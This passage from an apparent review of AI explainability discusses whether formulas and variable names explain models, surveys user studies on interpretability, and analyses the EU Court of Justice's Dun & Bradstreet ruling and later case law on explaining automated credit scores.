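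Even with sound concepts, the smaller table can be enormous. The bird model's 112 concepts give about 5 × 10³³ combinations. Barbiero and colleagues recommend building the function from small parts that each use few concepts. If each of the 200 species depended on only five concepts, the table would have 32 rows per species and 6,400 in total. However, leaving out concepts may make the model less accurate.

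### Swapped names that pass

In another example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model's concept scores have Latin labels. For a picture of a zero, the score labelled *nulla* (used here for "zero") is 0, the score labelled *unum* ("one") is 1, and the model predicts *par* ("even"). The translation turns *nulla* into "one", *unum* into "zero" and *par* into "even".

Both routes give the same result. The model's answer translates as "even", and a person who reads the translated concepts, "not a one" and "zero", also concludes that the digit is even. The translation is also sound, because the score labelled *unum* does respond to zeros. But anyone who reads the Latin labels directly will believe that the model has detected a one.

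Barbiero and colleagues explain that this can happen when the data and the model allow several indistinguishable ways to assign names. Choosing the right one takes additional information. Designers can fix the meanings before training, as Koh and colleagues did for the knee model, or compare the scores with known examples after training and swap the labels.

Swapped names can do more harm if nobody has checked that the translation is sound. A vehicle that travels for 4 s at a mean speed of 7 m/s covers 28 m. If the translation swaps the two inputs, the reader believes that it travelled for 7 s at 4 m/s. The basic test still passes for every journey, because multiplication gives the same result in either order. The reader therefore gets every distance right but nearly every travel time wrong, a mistake that one stopwatch measurement would reveal. Swapping initial velocity and acceleration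 in the distance formula does make the test fail. With an initial velocity of 3 m/s, a time of 4 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the reader would expect 32 m instead of 28 m.

### Disagreements about words and about models

The four main proposals describe the two halves of the distance formula as follows.

| Proposal | The formula without names | The names |
|---|---|---|
| Montavon and colleagues | not an explanation | must come before any explanation |
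| Erasmus and colleagues | an explanation | an interpretation of it |
| Gambhir and colleagues | interpretable | necessary for explainability but not enough |
| Barbiero and colleagues | functional transparency | semantic transparency |

Some of these differences are only in wording. Gambhir and colleagues would call the bare formula interpretable but not yet explainable, while Erasmus and colleagues would call it an explanation that still needs interpreting. In both cases, the reader can calculate 28 but doesn't know that it is a distance. The dispute over whether a list of weights explains a network is also mostly about wording, because Erasmus and colleagues agree that a radiologist who receives the list won't understand the network.

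Requiring meaningful inputs first, as Montavon and colleagues do, seems too strong as a general rule. Their order suggests that people can't learn anything useful about a model before its variables have meanings, or at least that what they learn isn't an explanation. But Bushnaq and colleagues worked out from the weights what one pair of pieces in their language model does, before they had a name for it.

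Researchers also disagree about whether meaningful names for the variables are enough. A teacher who can use Rowan and Doostan's formula to calculate exam marks from hours of revision passes the test that Barbiero and colleagues propose. Gambhir and colleagues would still ask how the formula connects with existing knowledge. The teacher needs to know this before advising students, and choosing different names for the variables won't provide the answer.

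The proposals also differ on how much of the function a person must understand or control. Montavon and colleagues accept a description of a network's behaviour from outside, whereas Barbiero and colleagues want users to be able to change a model's constants. How much is needed depends on whether the person will use, check or change the model.

The hardest disagreement is over whether matching answers are evidence of understanding. Alex and Pat, students interviewed by Kuo and colleagues, would get the same result on the test because both answered correctly, although only Pat read the equation as a whole. Erasmus and colleagues regard understanding as partly psychological, so on their view someone would have to study the readers as well as the answers.

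## What readers understood when given formulas, words and diagrams

If understanding is partly psychological, as Erasmus and colleagues think, researchers have to test explanations on readers, but they seldom do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that claim people can interpret rules written in formal logic. None reported a test on anyone but its own authors.

Engineers use such rules to state what a robot must and mustn't do. In signal temporal logic, each condition applies to a period of time. Siu and colleagues quote this rule from an earlier paper:

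(φ1 ∧ φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ3)

where φ1 = G[470,491](z < 1.69), φ2 = G[473,490](vy ≥ 3.31) and φ3 = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

G means "at every moment in this period" and F means "at some moment in it". The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". In words, the rule can be satisfied in two ways. Either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and vy stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490, or z fails to stay below 1.69 and y drops below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. The translation removes the symbols, but a reader still doesn't know what z is or why 1.69 matters.

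### Sixty-two people and a robot's rules

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory showed 62 people maps of a game of capture the flag. The blue team's robots had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red robots. Each map came with a rule for the blue team, and participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rule.

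Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as English text with each condition on its own line, and some as decision trees. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33%, and always answering "valid" would have averaged 50%, because half of the rules were valid. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants tended to prefer the English text. The complexity of the rule made no significant difference either, but all the rules were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

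Most mistakes involved rules that allowed a losing plan. Suppose a rule tells a robot to fetch the flag but doesn't tell it to keep away from the red robots. The rule is invalid because the robot could follow it, run into a red robot and lose. Someone who imagines only a winning plan, in which the robot goes around them, will call the rule valid. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants did this, because most of their answers were wrong for invalid rules but right for valid ones.

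Thirteen of the participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Familiarity was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28). The familiar group was very confident, and equally so when wrong and when right. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods don't often check rules by hand, so they may have lacked practice at this task.

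These results suggest that putting a formula into words isn't enough to make it understandable. The English text explained every logical symbol, but people still couldn't reliably work out what the rule allowed. An earlier study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, which Siu and colleagues cite, also supports this. Students on a formal specification course interpreted 89% of the symbols correctly, but only 63% of the incomplete operations. The capture-the-flag experiment can't show how much meaningful variables help, because Siu and colleagues didn't compare them with meaningless ones.

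The low scores also depend on the question. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reports a study of loan and fraud models in which participants saw a single-term equation and three simpler rules derived from it. When asked how a stated condition affected the prediction, they gave correct answers 92% to 100% of the time for all four forms. That question is like asking whether a longer time means a longer distance in the distance formula, while the capture-the-flag question is more like asking whether a car will stop before the junction at every speed the formula allows.

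### The cost of a new concept

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which features of an explanation slow readers down. They invented aliens who needed recipes or medicines, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a list of rules, and one rule, for example, recommended dairy or vegetables when an alien was calm. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would change the result.

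Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take overly long breaks. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| one more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| concepts written out in place, not defined by name | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
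| one more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| one more item in each recommendation | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| one more repetition of a condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

The first two effects were significant in both settings, the next two in only one, and the last in neither. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty affected response time instead because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

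The second row surprised them, because they had expected names to help. The distance formula can illustrate the choice. A reader can have it in one line, or with an intermediate concept:

mean speed = x1 + ½·x3·x2

distance = mean speed · x2

The second line is simple, but the reader has to go back to the first to use it. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the explanations harder to scan.

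They measured how much time a new concept adds the first time someone uses it. Each question was about a different alien, so participants had little chance to benefit from a concept later. But a traveller who thinks in mean speeds can use the idea on every journey, and a grandmaster who learns a concept from AlphaZero can use it in many games. The extra six seconds are a reason not to define a concept that the reader will need only once.

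People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about what would happen after a change than to make simple predictions, and they made more mistakes. A formula contains the answer to every such question, but readers may find that answer hard to work out.

### What child-welfare screeners asked for

Lage and colleagues deliberately removed prior knowledge from their study, but child-welfare screeners have a great deal of it. In the United States, these screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help them. The model predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. It is a weighted sum of 461 inputs, about as simple as a function of that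 many inputs can be.

The screeners first tried the scores on past cases. They tended to ignore a score that contradicted their own judgement, and one team said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score." They asked for several things:

- the reasons for each prediction
- the importance of each factor
- the steps the model takes
- what would have to change to lower the child's risk

The model can't provide the last of these, because it learned correlations rather than causes. Some screeners also wanted to see similar past cases, but others feared this would bias their decisions.

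The researchers built a tool called Sibyl and tested it with 13 screeners. The screeners said that a list of how much each factor had raised or lowered the score was helpful in 91.8% of case analyses. They found a display for trying out changes helpful in 16.4%, and never chose a general ranking of the factors. These figures measure what screeners liked, not whether they made better decisions. The most common reason they gave for trusting the model was that they agreed with its score.

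In a separate test, 12 data scientists and social scientists also found the list the most helpful. They reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case and so deferred to the model.

The researchers also adapted their wording to the screeners, who were more familiar with the word "factor" than with "feature", the usual term in machine learning. The researchers called a contribution "positive" if it raised the score, but for a screener a higher risk is bad news. Sibyl therefore shows "risk factors" and "protective factors", the terms screeners already used.

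*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) looks back on this project and four others. It reports that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the factors rather than the model or the type of explanation. People had chosen all the factors by hand and written them in ordinary language, but one still read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

A name alone therefore isn't enough, and Zytek and colleagues separate several properties that a factor may need.

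| Property | Requirement | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | uses words or codes that users know | x12 |
| Human-worded | is phrased as users would say it | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | is a real quantity that users can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | has a plausible connection with the result | missing dates of birth as a sign of safety |

In the last example, a screener saw that a child's risk score had fallen because both parents' dates of birth were missing. The screener knew what the factor meant and how it changed the score, but couldn't imagine why it would protect a child. The asthma patients in Lipton's pneumonia example raise the same question. In both cases, a reader can tell from the factor's name that something is odd, but not why.

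Less abstract factors are sometimes more useful. Security analysts looking for attacks preferred the original network logs to quantities calculated from them, because they had to investigate particular entries. Doctors often found a patient's recorded pulse more useful than its average. Developers who want to improve a model usually need its variables in the form the model uses.

Zytek and colleagues conclude that models are only as interpretable as their features. Their long experience in five fields makes this plausible, but they didn't test it by showing screeners the same model with two sets of feature names.

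### Changing the names and keeping the function

None of the experiments above replaced meaningful variable names with anonymous ones while keeping the function the same. Ma and colleagues ran such an experiment on language models, but their result may not apply to people, who have read far less physics. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that measured interpretability with a user study.

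*Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) uses a design that comes close. Participants examine explanations of a model twice, once with correct labels and once with the labels of two inputs, longitude and the number of households, changed. With the changed labels, a household's latitude looks very important and its longitude unimportant, which should seem odd because a position needs both. Participants rank the inputs, rate how plausible the explanation is and say whether they noticed any errors.

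This tests whether readers use names to detect a mistake. A third version, with the inputs labelled x1, x2 and so on, could test whether names also help them follow the function. Another group could receive the names without the function.

Meaningful names can help a reader who wants to know about the world, but they may also mislead one who has to predict what the model will do. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and colleagues with computer scientists trained in Z, a formal language. When a specification referred to things in the real world, participants tended to reason informally about those things rather than about the specification itself. Similarly, a reader who knows that the distance formula describes a braking car may answer that the car stays where it stopped. That is true of the car, but the formula gives a shrinking distance.

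Researchers can also choose inputs that people understand. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of how understandable the inputs in two datasets were, then selected inputs for a model by weighing these ratings against accuracy. They considered the resulting explanations more understandable "at face value" and left testing with users for later. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, 2026) reports some changes in explanation quality and recommends interviews to learn more.

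The rating questions in that work separate parts of a mapping that are easy to confuse. For a credit score, they ask whether a person knows what it measures, understands its units and can tell whether a given value is high or low. Someone may know that the score describes creditworthiness but not whether 580 is good. Choosing different inputs also changes the model, however, so a better explanation might come from a simpler function as well as clearer names.

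### A formula explained at five levels

*Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) defines five levels of detail for explaining a formula, to give readers the simplest explanation that is still faithful to it. The last column of the table applies these levels to the distance formula, for positive inputs.

| Level | What the text covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | overall trend | The distance grows with all three inputs. |
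| 2 | each term and its direction | Velocity times time adds to the distance, and so does acceleration times time squared. |
| 3 | relative size of the effects | The velocity term matters more at first, and the acceleration term matters more later. |
| 4 | curves and interactions | Doubling the time doubles the first term and quadruples the second. |
| 5 | full mathematical reading | Multiply velocity by time, then add half the acceleration times the time squared. |

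One language model receives the formula and describes it at the first level. Another tries to reconstruct the formula from that description. A program then compares the two formulas on 200 sets of inputs. If their outputs never differ by more than 2% of the standard deviation of the data, the description passes. Otherwise, the first model writes another description at the next level.

Mayrhuber and colleagues did this 250 times on five datasets, with formulas of 3 to 17 nodes. In 84% of the runs, a text passed at one of the five levels. Of the texts that passed, 63.3% did so at the second level and 4.8% at the first.

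It is a little surprising that so many texts passed at the second level. The example in the table doesn't mention the ½, so anyone who rebuilt the formula from it would get the wrong distance. Texts that pass this early must contain more numbers than the level's description suggests, and some may just be the formula in words. A formula put into words would be faithful, but Siu and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to think it would help a reader much.

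The check also covers only the function, so a text that refers to x1 and x2 can pass as easily as one that refers to velocity and time. It doesn't test whether the formula is any good, either. On one artificial dataset, the formulas had an R² of at most 0.30, but 90% of the runs produced a faithful text. Mayrhuber and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because users learn what the model does even if the model is poor. But users who aren't told how poor it is could assume that an accurate description of the model also describes the world accurately.

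They didn't test the texts on people. They plan to ask specialists whether second-level explanations are useful or whether more detail would help.

### Knowing what an output means for one's purpose

A reader can follow a faithful explanation and still not know what to do. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Broniatowski (2021) treats explanation and interpretation as separate mental processes. He defines an explanation as an account of how a system produced its output, and an interpretation as a grasp of what the output means for a person's goals. When a car's warning light comes on, the explanation may be that the computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the driver's interpretation is that the car needs a mechanic.

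He also describes a model that advises doctors on antibiotics. It estimates a 5 to 10% probability that a patient's infection is bacterial, and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation is that the model multiplies symptoms such as fever and cough by their weights and adds up the results. The interpretation is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects and could harm others by promoting resistance. A doctor who understands this may still prescribe them to a patient who is especially vulnerable to bacteria.

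This distinction differs from the one between a formula and the names of its variables. A person with both can calculate that the car braking from 20 m/s stops after 40 m. If a level crossing is 35 m ahead, the driver needs to know that the car won't stop in time. Neither the formula nor the variable names include the crossing, so someone has to supply that information.

Broniatowski draws on fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people remember information at several levels of precision at once. They prefer to decide using the least precise level that still captures a meaningful difference, such as "won't stop in time". In an experiment he cites, a transparent model with few inputs didn't improve people's predictions, and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes by giving them too much information. People differ in how much detail they want and in how well they can draw meaning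 from it.

Expertise alone doesn't predict what a reader needs. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Suresh, Gomez and colleagues object to ranking people from novice to expert. They distinguish knowledge of theory, skill with tools and personal experience, each of which can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. These distinctions fit the experiments well, since Siu's experts knew the theory of formal logic but may have had little practice in checking rules, and the screeners knew a lot about families but little about regression.

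The reader's purpose matters too. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car processed its inputs. A court needs to know which rules led to the decision and who is responsible for the damage. The passenger may only want to know that the car was trying to save a life, which is an explanation by purpose, like the one for Páez's alarm clock.

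Asking people which explanation they like is an unreliable way to find out what they need. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Langer in which people were satisfied with empty statements that had the form of an explanation. Preferences also vary by profession. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, the study of loan and fraud models, people who worked in finance or risk chose the rule that gives the direction of each effect in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose point-based rules in 72%. The finance and risk group chose the equation in only 14% of assessments and the AI researchers in 10%, although nearly everyone had read it correctly. But the study didn't show participants how accurately each form predicted, and some might have accepted the equation if they had known what the simpler rules left out.

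## A credit score before the EU's Court of Justice

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what a company has to tell someone who fails an automated credit check. Such a person usually wants to know whether the result was a mistake and how to object. The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

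### A refusal over €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated assessment that her finances were too weak, made by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data counted equally towards it. It challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything more. In 2019 a federal court ruled that she couldn't understand from this information how the company had arrived at the score. Dun & Bradstreet then disclosed nothing more, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had done enough.

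CK took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed four things as the minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. A check was warranted because the information the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal showed the opposite. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure the GDPR requires.

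### What "meaningful information" means

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect a person. It entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to learn the significance and expected consequences of the processing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a six-year debate over whether such provisions create a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman thought they did. Wachter and colleagues disagreed, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding. Selbst and Powles thought the various rights together required explanations in practice.

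The Court of Justice held that the right exists, and reached its content in three steps.

1. **Wording.** The Dutch version of the GDPR has a word for "useful" where the English has "meaningful", and the Romanian has one for "relevant". The English and German words can mean both that people can understand the information and that it is of some value to them. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles". The right therefore covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles that turned the personal data into a result.
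2. **Context.** Article 12 requires companies to provide such information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.
3. **Purpose.** Article 22 gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it. They can't do this effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

A company therefore doesn't meet its duty by merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the calculation in detail. The Court considered neither concise and intelligible enough. The capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues supports this, since people who received a rule in plain English still often misjudged what it allowed. But the Court added that a company can't refuse to explain a calculation just because it is complicated.

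The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how it used them. The provisional English text of the judgment doesn't contain those words, and the press release isn't binding, but a company can hardly explain a procedure without saying what it does with the data.

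The Court also suggested that it could be enough for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. It left that judgment to the Vienna court, which still had to decide the case.

The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the equally weighted one it described to her, it must explain how it reached the real one.

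### Three explanations of an invented score

Suppose that an operator accepts customers who score at least 60 and calculates the score as

score = 20 + 3·x1 + 2·x2/(1 + x3)

Here x1 is the number of years at the current address, x2 is monthly income in hundreds of euros, and x3 is the number of missed payments on record. A customer has lived at her address for one year, earns €2,400 a month and has one missed payment. Her score is 20 + 3 + 48/2 = 47, so the operator turns her down. The record is wrong, because the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name.

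If she receives only the formula and the inputs (1, 24, 1), she can calculate her score of 47. She can also work out that she would have scored 71, enough for a contract, if x3 had been 0. But she doesn't know that x3 counts missed payments, so she has no reason to object to it.

If the operator tells her only that it considered her address, income and payment record, she can ask to see the record and find the mistake, but she can't tell whether correcting it would get her the contract or whether a higher income would help more.

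The operator could instead write: "You scored 47 and needed 60. We based your score on your one year at your address, your income of €2,400 and one missed payment. The missed payment halved the points for your income, from 48 to 24. Without it, you would have scored 71 and we would have accepted you." The applicant would then know which entry to dispute and why it matters.

| Explanation | Shows which data the operator used | Shows how the data affected the result | Likely to meet the judgment |
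|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | no | only through arithmetic | no |
| Named factors alone | yes | no | no |
| Factors and their effects in plain words | yes | yes | yes |

The letter in the last row contains only part of the function. The customer couldn't use it to calculate the score of someone with three missed payments, but she doesn't need to. The Court requires named factors and as much of the function as a person needs to understand and contest her own result.

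The court also ruled only that communicating a "complex" formula is not enough by itself. With its variables named, the invented formula is short enough for many people to use, and a court might accept it with a few words of guidance. A court would be less likely to accept a formula that combines hundreds of factors.

### When a true answer misleads

The operator could also truthfully tell the customer that an income of €3,700 would have been enough, since 20 + 3 + 74/2 = 60. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that people may read more into such statements than a complex model supports. A loan applicant may assume, for example, that the advice will still hold when she is two years older.

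Even the simple invented score has this problem. If the customer finds a job that pays €3,700 in another town and moves there, her years at the address fall to zero and her score is 57. The operator would turn her down again, even though what it told her about her first application was correct.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far statements of this kind help people contest decisions. The invented case suggests that they are of limited help partly because the company chooses which change to mention. A company that mentions only the €3,700 gives the customer a target but no hint that her record contains a mistake. It is therefore important that she can also understand which data the company used, as the judgment separately requires.

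### Who still needs the formula

A clear letter can still be wrong, and the customer can't tell from it whether the operator really halved the points for her income. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court on the case, wanted people to be able to verify that the method and criteria led to the result. He also thought a company should describe how it weights its criteria but needn't disclose an algorithm, because people without technical training couldn't understand it. A company may choose to disclose one if it adds an explanation.

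The Court's final answer doesn't include his verification test. CK's experience shows why he proposed it, since the company's account of her credit standing didn't fit the refusal. An expert who has the formula and the inputs can recalculate a score of 47 in seconds and would notice if the operator had used a different rule. This is presumably why the Vienna court's expert asked for the formula. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, which can include the formula.

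The authorities need the variables' names too, because anyone checking whether a score treats women differently has to know which variable stands for sex, or which others might reveal it.

The Court also held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access where doing so would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because a country can't decide the outcome of every case in advance.

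The judgment therefore leaves open whether a formula explains a model. Erasmus and colleagues could agree that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK something easier to understand and still call the formula an explanation. The Court decided what a company owes the person it has assessed, who may have no training in mathematics. An auditor may need the formula even if that person could not use it.

### Rulings since the judgment

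Two weeks later, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote in a circular that the Court had set a high standard. It said that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, and that companies would have to address the individual case.

The most detailed application came from a court in Wiesbaden in late 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the case of someone who had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96%, and the bank refused the loan. The applicant had no missed payments on file. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must now:

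- identify the data it used and explain why they help to predict creditworthiness
- rank them by their influence on the score
- explain how changes to them would alter the score
- explain why 85.96% counted as a "significantly increased to high risk"

The company doesn't have to reveal its formula. The last item on the list shows that people need to know what a model's output means, as well as what its inputs mean. Many people would mistake 85.96% for a good result even if they understood every variable that went into it.

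SCHUFA has also announced a new score with 12 criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. Each criterion has a published number of points, which customers can add up themselves. The complete formula for such a score could be part of an explanation that the customer understands. The Wiesbaden judges took the plan into account when they rejected SCHUFA's reasons for secrecy.

Other courts disagree about who can claim an explanation. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank or other company "draws strongly" on it. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that German courts of first instance have tended to interpret this broadly. For example, a court in Bamberg inferred from the score's commercial use and from banks' letters that the score played a decisive role.

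In April 2025 LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, took a narrower view, holding that a company has no duty to explain a score where there is no automated decision, and that it can treat its algorithm as a trade secret. Later that month LG Bayreuth (2025), another regional court, held that an agency must explain which data affect a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy doesn't prevent this.

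The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, also requires an actual decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The data protection authority later ordered the credit agency to give him the information that Article 15(1)(h) covers, and a lower court upheld the order because such scores could lead to an automatic refusal. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that someone had made a specific decision based on the score that seriously affected him. This makes the right hard to use for people who only suspect that a score has counted against them.

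Germany's Federal Court of Justice may limit the right in a similar way. At a hearing in June, its judges seemed likely to overturn a broad ruling against SCHUFA, and they plan to announce their decision on 21 October 2026 (ad-hoc-news, 2026).

### Reasons that no formula contains

Some critics want explanations to go beyond the model. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that formulas and weights are of little use to consumers, and that tools designed for developers often confuse everyone else. He wants banks to justify their decisions as judges do, by giving the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them.

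This would fill a gap, because a customer may understand exactly how her address affected the invented score and still ask why a lender should care how long she has lived there. She can't learn the reason from the formula or the names of its variables.

But Górski's comparison also carries a risk, because he accepts that the reasons a judge gives may differ from what led her to the decision. If a bank's reasons could differ from its model in the same way, the bank could give a customer a respectable argument that had nothing to do with her score. The Court's requirement to describe the procedure actually applied should prevent this, so it is better to give a justification alongside a faithful explanation than in place of one.

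*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also argues that explanations are not enough to contest a decision, and that Article 22 of the GDPR may entitle people to other evidence as well.

### The AI Act and American credit law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that involve most types of high-risk system listed in the Act and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

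Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover consumer credit scores, because a 2023 directive on consumer credit provides one. The directive's right applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, and is due to take effect on 20 November 2026.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because the article applies only to high-risk systems but is outside the chapter that contains those duties. What the article requires is also unsettled. According to EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice whether it entitles a phone customer to know how a company generated automated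 invoices. EU Law Radar lists a question from another case, C-245/25, about whether an expert's check of the AI's result is enough.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or how it affected the result. The lender must also name the factors that actually affected the decision, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness.

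American law thus lets a lender name the factors without giving the formula, as long as it names the right ones. An American lender that used the invented score could write "missed payments", and the customer could find the false entry, but she would not learn that removing it would raise her score from 47 to 71.
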